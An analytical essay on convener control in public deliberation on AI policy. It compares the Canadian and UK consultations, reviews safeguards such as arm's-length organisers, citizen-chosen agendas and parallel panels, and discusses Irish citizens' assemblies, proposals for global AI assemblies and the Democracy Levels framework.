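| | UK copyright consultation | Canadian AI strategy consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 10 weeks | 1 month |
| Convener's preference | One named option out of four | No options, but questions that assume growth |
| Who sorted the answers | About 80 officials | Four AI models and a survey program, with human checks |
| What critics did | Answered in large numbers | Refused to answer and held their own consultation |
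| What followed | The government dropped its preferred option and left the law unchanged | The government published its strategy in June 2026 |

The British government made its plan easier to oppose by stating its preference. Newspapers could report that 3 per cent of respondents supported the plan, and campaigners knew which paragraph to attack. The Canadian critics had no proposal to reject, so they could only dispute the questions, and their boycott left other people to answer them. Environmental groups faced the same choice before the British events on nuclear power in 2007 and also withdrew. The Canadian signatories believed that taking part would lend legitimacy to a decision the government had already made. That worry was reasonable, but their absence probably made the official tally somewhat more favourable to AI.

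Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched the strategy, called AI for All, on 4 June. Canada is among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale, and Carney said that this risked undermining public trust, driving talent and start-ups abroad and leaving critical parts of the industry under foreign control (Docto, 2026, *'No one asked for this'*). By that argument for urgency, a longer consultation would have added to the risk. But the government took four months to draft the strategy after the summary came out, so a few more weeks of public consultation would not have lengthened the timetable much.

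The strategy stresses public trust and sovereignty, according to *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026). Many respondents had asked for both, but both were also among the focus areas the government announced in October 2025, so the strategy doesn't show whether the responses changed it. In the British case, the change is visible because the government had committed to a position in print beforehand.

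The department allowed two months for its next consultation, on AI transparency, which opened on 23 July 2026. It also published a discussion paper to accompany the survey (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada*, 2026). The longer deadline addresses one of the critics' complaints, but the government again chose the subjects, five this time, including the labelling of AI-generated content and the tracking of serious incidents. In October 2026 campaigners published another open letter, AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, asking for permanent seats on the prime minister's new advisory council, where they could have a say before the next set of questions goes out.

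## Safeguards against convener control, and how well they work

Canadian campaigners wanted seats on the advisory council to influence the government's questions before it published them. Conveners can give up some of their control in other ways, or at least let outsiders watch how they use it. Each of these eight safeguards protects only some steps of a deliberation from convener control.

| Safeguard | Steps it protects | Where conveners have tried it |
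|---|---|---|
| An organiser at arm's length from the commissioner | Recruitment, briefings, speakers, facilitation | Climate Assembly UK |
| A balanced advisory committee with published names | Briefings and choice of experts | A British dialogue on GM food, 2009–10 |
| Published remit, briefings and minutes | Any step that leaves a document | Most national assemblies, in part |
| Members' power to change the agenda or call witnesses | Options and experts | South Australia's nuclear waste jury |
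| A standing body in which citizens choose topics | Topic, and sometimes the remit | East Belgium, Paris, Brussels |
| Several funders with opposed interests | Question and menu | Hardly anywhere |
| Independent evaluation | None at the time, but later events can learn from it | The British and French climate assemblies |
| Parallel panels with different frames | Frame, briefing and menu | Nowhere on AI, it seems |

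Nobody seems to have compared assemblies that had one of these safeguards with similar assemblies that lacked it. The evidence comes from single cases. When nothing went wrong, it is hard to tell whether the safeguard worked, because the convener may never have wanted to steer the outcome.

### An organiser at arm's length

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published principles for public deliberation in 2020. Under one of them, a coordinating team separate from the commissioning authority runs the process and makes the final decisions about procedure. A ministry that wants a particular answer therefore cannot pick the speakers itself.

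Independent organisers usually become involved only after the commissioner has written the remit. Involve was independent of the British Parliament, but it ran Climate Assembly UK from a list of topics that the select committees had given it. Organisers also hope for more work from the same commissioners, which gives them a reason not to challenge a slanted question. A separate firm can still present misleading material, as a standards board found after the 2007 events on nuclear power.

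The OECD's principles are voluntary, and the OECD does not inspect assemblies. The principles spread mainly through advice. The people who developed the OECD's toolbox on deliberation later founded the non-profit DemocracyNext, whose *Assembling an Assembly Guide* turns the principles into instructions for any city or ministry that wants to hold an assembly. A commissioner who follows the advice on recruitment but ignores the advice on independence risks only criticism.

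### Advisory committees whose members have names

In 2009 the UK's Food Standards Agency set up a steering group to oversee a public dialogue on GM food. Two members resigned the following year: Helen Wallace, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, and Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science and the steering group's vice-chair. Both thought the exercise favoured GM food. The government abandoned it that autumn, before the public had deliberated.

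The British steering group alerted the public to problems when members resigned. A known critic's name on a briefing gives readers some reason to trust it, because she can withdraw her name and newspapers will notice if she does. The unnamed committee that vetted Meta's material on AI glasses could not have warned the public in this way. But the British resignations also ended with no dialogue at all, which suits anyone who would rather the public were not consulted. If resignations can end a process, the most determined committee members have a veto, and they may use it to protect their own interests.

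Publishing the names of committee members doesn't guarantee useful balance. The French climate convention's governance committee had a mixed, publicly known membership, but its work plan left out energy supply. A committee split evenly between supporters and opponents of a policy can agree on a framing of the issue that neither side has reason to question.

### Publishing the papers

Outsiders can challenge a convener's choices only if they can see them. Greenpeace won its complaint about the nuclear events because it could point to specific statements in the material. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published enough data from their online exercise for anyone to check how many of the organizers' seed statements made it into the final list of principles.

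Publication works worst for choices that nobody wrote down, or wrote down only in private. For example, the question put to Climate Assembly UK was public, but it did not mention the topics that the organisers could drop. A convener that takes publication seriously would release its instructions to the organiser and the options it rejected, but few do.

The Irish assemblies streamed their presentations online but kept the table discussions private, because people speak more freely without an audience. As a result, no minutes will show a facilitator cutting off an awkward topic. Transparency is also less useful when it comes late, because a critic who first sees the briefing on the morning of the event can only complain afterwards, as Greenpeace did, when the government may already have decided.

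### Letting members change the agenda

Members have generally used this power when they had it. Panels in South Australia, British Columbia and Britain all added possible witnesses or sessions, and each time the organisers fitted the additions into a programme they had already designed. An extra session takes up an afternoon, but a new question could force the organiser to redesign the whole process. Members rarely get a new question added without a confrontation like the one over the French carbon tax.

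When members can request speakers or ballot options, it matters when organisers ask them, because newcomers seldom know what is missing. Organisers of an AI panel that meets for two weekends could ask at the end of the first, while there is still time to book another speaker, and again before the vote, when members know which option they want on the ballot. Both are easy to do. The harder problem is that a few confident members can use this power on everyone's behalf, so organisers should put proposed changes to a vote of the whole panel.

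### Bodies in which citizens choose the topics

The safeguards described so far all leave the choice of subject to someone in authority. A standing citizens' body can make that choice instead of the government, and Belgium's German-speaking community of about 80,000 people, often called East Belgium, was the first to go this far. In 2019 its parliament set up a permanent citizens' council by decree. The council's 24 members have all served on an earlier panel and stay for 18 months. They choose the topics and convene up to three assemblies a year, each of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot. The government, the parliamentary parties and residents who collect 100 signatures can suggest topics. Politicians must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any they reject.

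The council's early choices were working conditions in care, inclusive education and affordable housing, any of which a cautious minister could have picked. Letting the council set the agenda has not produced a radical one, which should reassure governments more than campaigners. The council may have chosen these topics because residents care about them, or because it looks for topics within the community's own powers.

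Paris gives assembly members more freedom and power. Since 2021 the city has had an assembly of 100 residents drawn by lot, who can ask for a review of a city policy, pick the theme of the participatory budget and draft a "citizens' bill" for the city council. The council adopted the first of these bills, on homelessness, in July 2024.

The Brussels regional parliament holds committees of 45 residents and 15 members of parliament. A petition with 1,000 signatures can propose a subject, though the parliament decides whether to take it up. The region's climate assembly has run in rounds since 2023, and members of one round choose a climate-related subject for the next.

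Saintraint (2026), who worked on deliberative committees at the French-speaking Brussels parliament before her doctorate, judges in *Gatekeepers or Guardians* that Belgium's permanent bodies still rely heavily on political will. A decree can require a parliament to reply to its citizens, but it can't make the majority interested, and a later majority can cut the budget or repeal the decree. The staff of a permanent body also gain influence over time because they remain while the members rotate.

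### Funders who want different answers

A funder has less room to shape the question if another funder who hopes for the opposite result must also approve it. Having several funders is not enough if they share an interest. The six companies behind the Industry-Wide Forum, for example, all stood to gain from people using AI agents. A forum on agents paid for jointly by Microsoft and a federation of trade unions would be a better test, because each could refuse a briefing that the other had slanted.

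Having opposing groups convene an assembly or consultation together is a sound idea but almost untried, probably in part because conveners dislike sharing control. Unions and privacy groups have far less money than technology companies, so the partners would need equal votes regardless of how much they contributed. Opponents might also agree on a question so bland that neither side would mind the answer.

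### Independent evaluation

Most of the good evidence about convener influence exists because a convener gave researchers access. The studies of the British and French climate assemblies and the GM Nation? debate all depended on such access, and all were published too late to help participants.

Evaluators also tend to arrive after the remit is settled and then study the assembly's meetings. Saintraint argues that they should study the dealings between commissioner and organiser as well, from before the members first meet until after the assembly ends. Many of the decisions that shape an assembly's conclusions are made in those dealings, but commissioners are least willing to let observers into them.

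When there is no money for a full study, organisers usually survey the members, who tend to be complimentary and, as at EPFL, cannot judge speakers they never heard. The field is also small, and David Farrell, who taught the British Columbia assembly, later both advised and studied the Irish ones. This has not made his work worse, but a convener who wants a detached evaluator might do better to hire an auditor or a political scientist who has never run a mini-public.

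### Parallel panels

Planning cells all receive the same briefing, so only a comparison of panels with different conveners and briefings could reveal a slant. Organisations in many countries came close to running such a test by accident when they held lay panels on GM food around the turn of the century. John Dryzek, a political theorist, and his colleagues compared several of these panels in 2009 and found that they leaned towards caution even where governments and industry were enthusiastic, a pattern that no single convener can have produced.

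Panels may agree partly because their conveners all shared a frame. The conferences that Jacques Mirenowicz criticised all started from gene technology, and another like them would not have answered his criticism. Testing for a shared frame requires giving one panel a different account of the problem, and somebody has to choose that account.

Running two citizens' juries with different briefings would cost far less than one deliberative poll, so cost is a weaker objection than it seems. The juries could still disagree by chance, but even one pair would show a minister which recommendations both juries made despite their different briefings.

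### Ireland, where the government runs its own assemblies

Ireland has held a constitutional convention and five citizens' assemblies since 2012, covering 18 topics, and it openly breaks the OECD's arm's-length rule. The two houses of parliament pass a resolution to set up each assembly. The Taoiseach (prime minister) then appoints its chair and secretary, who together make most of the decisions about how it runs. Micheál Martin, the current Taoiseach, has told parliament in a written answer that the assemblies "operate independently of Government". The same answer, in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), shows that his own department supports them administratively and had spent about €6.8 million on the five since 2016.

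Governments have shaped the assemblies before they started. A third of the members of the 2012 convention were politicians. According to Saintraint, the change to citizen-only panels came about because of abortion. An independent member of parliament had made an assembly on the subject a condition of supporting a minority government.

Civil servants who worked on the assemblies defended the arrangement in interviews with Saintraint and Jane Suiter, a political scientist at Dublin City University. They said the state already trusts them to run its core institutions, so it can trust them with assemblies too. The arrangement is also practical, because Ireland has no deliberation specialists of its own to hire and bringing in British contractors would be politically awkward. Saintraint adds that a government may take the results more seriously when it has chosen the chair, though it may also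 choose chairs who keep radical views out. Other scholars worry about the chair's influence over the choice of experts.

The procedures still improved. In 2018 the secretariat discovered that a recruiter working for its polling company had signed up seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. For the later assemblies on biodiversity and on Dublin's local government, civil servants ran the random selection themselves, opened it to residents who were not citizens, and arranged for members to be paid. Over the years, organisers have also published more, added site visits, and created an advisory group of people with lived experience of the subject alongside the expert group. Chairs and secretaries won many of these changes by negotiating with the governments that had appointed them.

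Saintraint thinks the lack of formal rules may have helped, because nobody had to amend a law to pay the members. Her account relies partly on officials' descriptions of their own reforms, which are likely to be favourable, but the reforms themselves are a matter of record. They improved the mix of participants and how members learned, but politicians still decided the topic and the remit.

The government's control does not appear to have shaped the result on abortion. In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy, which was more liberal than most politicians had expected. The following year, two-thirds of Irish voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Hardly any panel on AI will ever have its conclusions checked by a referendum, in which the whole electorate can vote after both sides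 have campaigned. The government's influence is harder to rule out in the 2023 assembly on drugs, which fell one vote short of recommending that cannabis be legalised. With a margin that small, almost any choice about the speakers or the ballot paper could have changed the result.

The commissioner regains control once the assembly ends. Ireland's assembly on gender equality recommended a constitutional duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government never put that recommendation to a vote. It instead proposed a clause under which the state would "strive" to support care, and in March 2024 almost three-quarters of voters rejected the clause, for several reasons.

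*Beyond Issue Selection*, by Saintraint and Suiter, uses surveys from the Irish assemblies between 2012 and 2023 to compare how far members thought politicians and officials controlled the agenda at each stage, from the choice of issue to the way the problem was described. The surveys include a standard set of questions about the quality of discussion. The conference abstract gives no findings. The design improves on asking only who picked the topic. It will be good at detecting heavy-handed control but may miss omissions that members don't notice. Suiter has worked with the Irish assemblies as a researcher for much of their history.

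### The Irish assembly on AI that nobody has called

An Irish parliamentary committee on AI has asked for a citizens' assembly twice. Its first interim report, in December 2025, made 85 recommendations (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). One was for an assembly on "Artificial Intelligence Digitalisation and Technology" (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*). The committee's second report repeated the request on 9 June 2026.

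A week later Martin answered 20 questions in parliament about the national strategy on AI. No one brought up an assembly, according to Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), not even Malcolm Byrne, the committee's chair, who spoke about children and social media. Martin talked instead about a forum where the government, unions and employers would discuss AI at work. In October he decided to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026), and announced the workplace forum. The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses* (2026) reports that on 3 November James Geoghegan, vice-chair of Byrne's committee, was still proposing an assembly. His party is in the governing coalition, but the government had not acted on the proposal.

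The weakness of this system is that it depends on the government's goodwill. Saintraint points out that only the Irish government can start an assembly, and that the present government has not held any. Even a commitment to hold an assembly does not guarantee one. The previous government committed itself to four, including one on the future of education, but in January 2024 a member of parliament was still asking when the education assembly would be held (Dáil Éireann, 2024). It is missing from the list of assemblies and their costs that Martin gave in 2025.

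If an assembly on AI goes ahead under the usual rules, Martin will appoint its chair. In June he told parliament that "too much of the debate can be on the challenge side", and in October he urged critics to concentrate on the positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). His government had also published its strategy in February, with 90 specific deliverables, so members would probably be asked how to carry out an existing policy. But the assembly on abortion went further than its commissioners had expected, even though the government had appointed its chair too. An Irish assembly on AI would be worth having even on these terms, provided that the resolution in parliament left room to question the strategy.

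### A world assembly on the pace of AI

Some proposals would take the choice away from national governments. In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, called for a global citizens' assembly independent of both governments and the leading AI companies. It would help set the pace at which companies develop the most powerful systems.

Landemore and Tang base their argument on the view that the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, is a stag hunt. In this game, each hunter would rather join the others and catch a stag, but will settle for a hare if he doubts that they will stay at their posts. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 3 to each country, racing ahead is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above two-thirds.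 Neither side has to be forced, but each needs enough assurance about the other. Landemore and Tang say this requires a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness whom all the parties believe. In their view, evaluators whom the companies engage, and who use the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government.

The convener's independence affects whether governments trust an assembly's verdict. If officials in Beijing suspect that Washington picked the experts, the verdict will not make them more confident of anything, and the same applies if officials in Washington suspect that Beijing did. That leaves open who would write the question, fund the assembly, and choose the experts.

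The funding, the choice of experts and the question are each difficult to settle without one of the excluded parties. The United Nations could pay, but governments fund and direct it. Foundations could pay, but much of the philanthropic money for work on AI risk comes from fortunes made in technology. The experts who know most about the newest systems mostly work for the companies, for government institutes, or for evaluators who need the companies' permission to access the systems. A fair list would have to include some of them, openly labelled, along with people who have nothing to gain. Asking "How fast should AI advance?" assumes that speed is the issue. Members from poorer countries might care more about who owns the systems, and a panel that could not say so would give their governments weak evidence.

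The month before, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had proposed something quite different, on the ground that time was short. Her plan has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots, which have about a billion users each, to ask people everywhere what they want from AI. A first draft of a global constitution for AI would be ready within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
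3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a final global assembly that can approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts. The UN would convene it, with public money.

In the opening stage, the companies would pay, ask the questions and summarise the answers with their own models. Landemore's sample questions are as open as any in this field, beginning with "What do you want this technology to do for you, if anything?" She acknowledges that the models are not neutral, citing an investigation by The Economist in which the values of 25 models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She wants several models to work on the draft so that their disagreements are recorded, but the record helps only if someone outside the companies reads it. She also advised OpenAI in 2023 on a programme that funded ten teams to find ways of collecting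 public input, and she writes that it achieved much less than the company's reach allowed.

Later stages of the plan are supposed to correct earlier ones. That could work, but whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else amends, and a draft that hundreds of millions of users had helped to write would carry a lot of authority in an assembly of perhaps a few hundred people. Holding the assemblies in some countries before their members had seen the companies' draft would show how much it influenced the others. The plan also does not specify who would choose the experts for the final assembly.

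### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect public deliberation to talks that governments are already holding. After the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, the campaign published recommendations for giving citizens a place in the next meeting. About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the ISWE Foundation, which helped to organise a global assembly on climate in 2021. That assembly was largely independent of governments. It presented its declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow but had little visible effect on the negotiations, so the campaign has good reason to want a formal place this time. However, the governments that grant a formal place can decide which subjects are open for discussion.

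The campaign's answer is partly to have local groups run their own community assemblies. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for them. If this works, hundreds of local hosts would choose speakers and find money, and no single host could steer the whole process. Power would shift to whoever writes the toolkit, because busy volunteers will copy its questions, and to whoever merges the local reports and so decides what "communities" told the UN. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had already listed a version of this idea, with local dialogues on a common framework and one global report.

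A less familiar option on the same list was for an expert group with its own budget to commission deliberations on AI from existing bodies, for instance by asking a standing climate assembly to look at AI's environmental impact. The experts would write the question and supply evidence, while the host assembly kept its own members, staff and rules. Unlike in most deliberations on AI, no single party would hold every role. The weak point is how the expert group is appointed.

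Some of those most worried about AI object to leaving the question to local people. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on an effective altruism forum, predicts that the safety of advanced AI would not come up by default in most countries' assemblies. It compares this to a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have dealt with air pollution and put off climate change. A convener who believes this will want to put safety in the briefing. That is a respectable reason for setting an agenda, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a bad one. The remedy is to publish the reason for including safety and let a critic of that view help write the briefing.

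*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, on the same forum, suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Both questions would have the assembly judge its likely convener, so they would test a convener's sincerity more than other questions. Governments and companies will therefore be slow to ask them, but a body that picks its own topics might take them up.

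### Grading how much a convener has given up

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues set out in 2024 with AI companies in mind, offers a way to assess how much control a convener has actually handed over. Its levels describe how decisions are made in a particular area. At the lowest level, one authority, such as a company, decides alone. At the next levels up, a public process informs the decision, and above those it makes the decision. At the highest level, the public system also decides when to hold a process and what it should be about, and can change the rules. The framework assesses the quality of the process separately, so a careful forum with a representative sample does not earn a high level if the company can ignore it.

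By this measure, Meta's forums and Anthropic's public constitution rank near the bottom, because both companies took advice but made the final decisions themselves. That description is fair, and more useful than debating whether the exercises were sincere. The ladder fits other cases less neatly. East Belgium's citizens choose the topics, which belongs near the top, but their parliament can reject their recommendations. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the convention's proposals unfiltered, but he had already set its subject and target. A convener can give up control over the agenda while keeping control over the outcome, or the reverse. Formal models of agenda control suggest that the agenda needs closer scrutiny, since even a binding vote can favour whoever wrote the proposal.

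The grade also depends on how the "area" is defined, and the convener usually defines it. A company could earn a very high level by giving the public a binding say over its chatbot's tone of voice and letting them call a new panel whenever they liked. It could do this without changing how it decides which models to build and when to release them.
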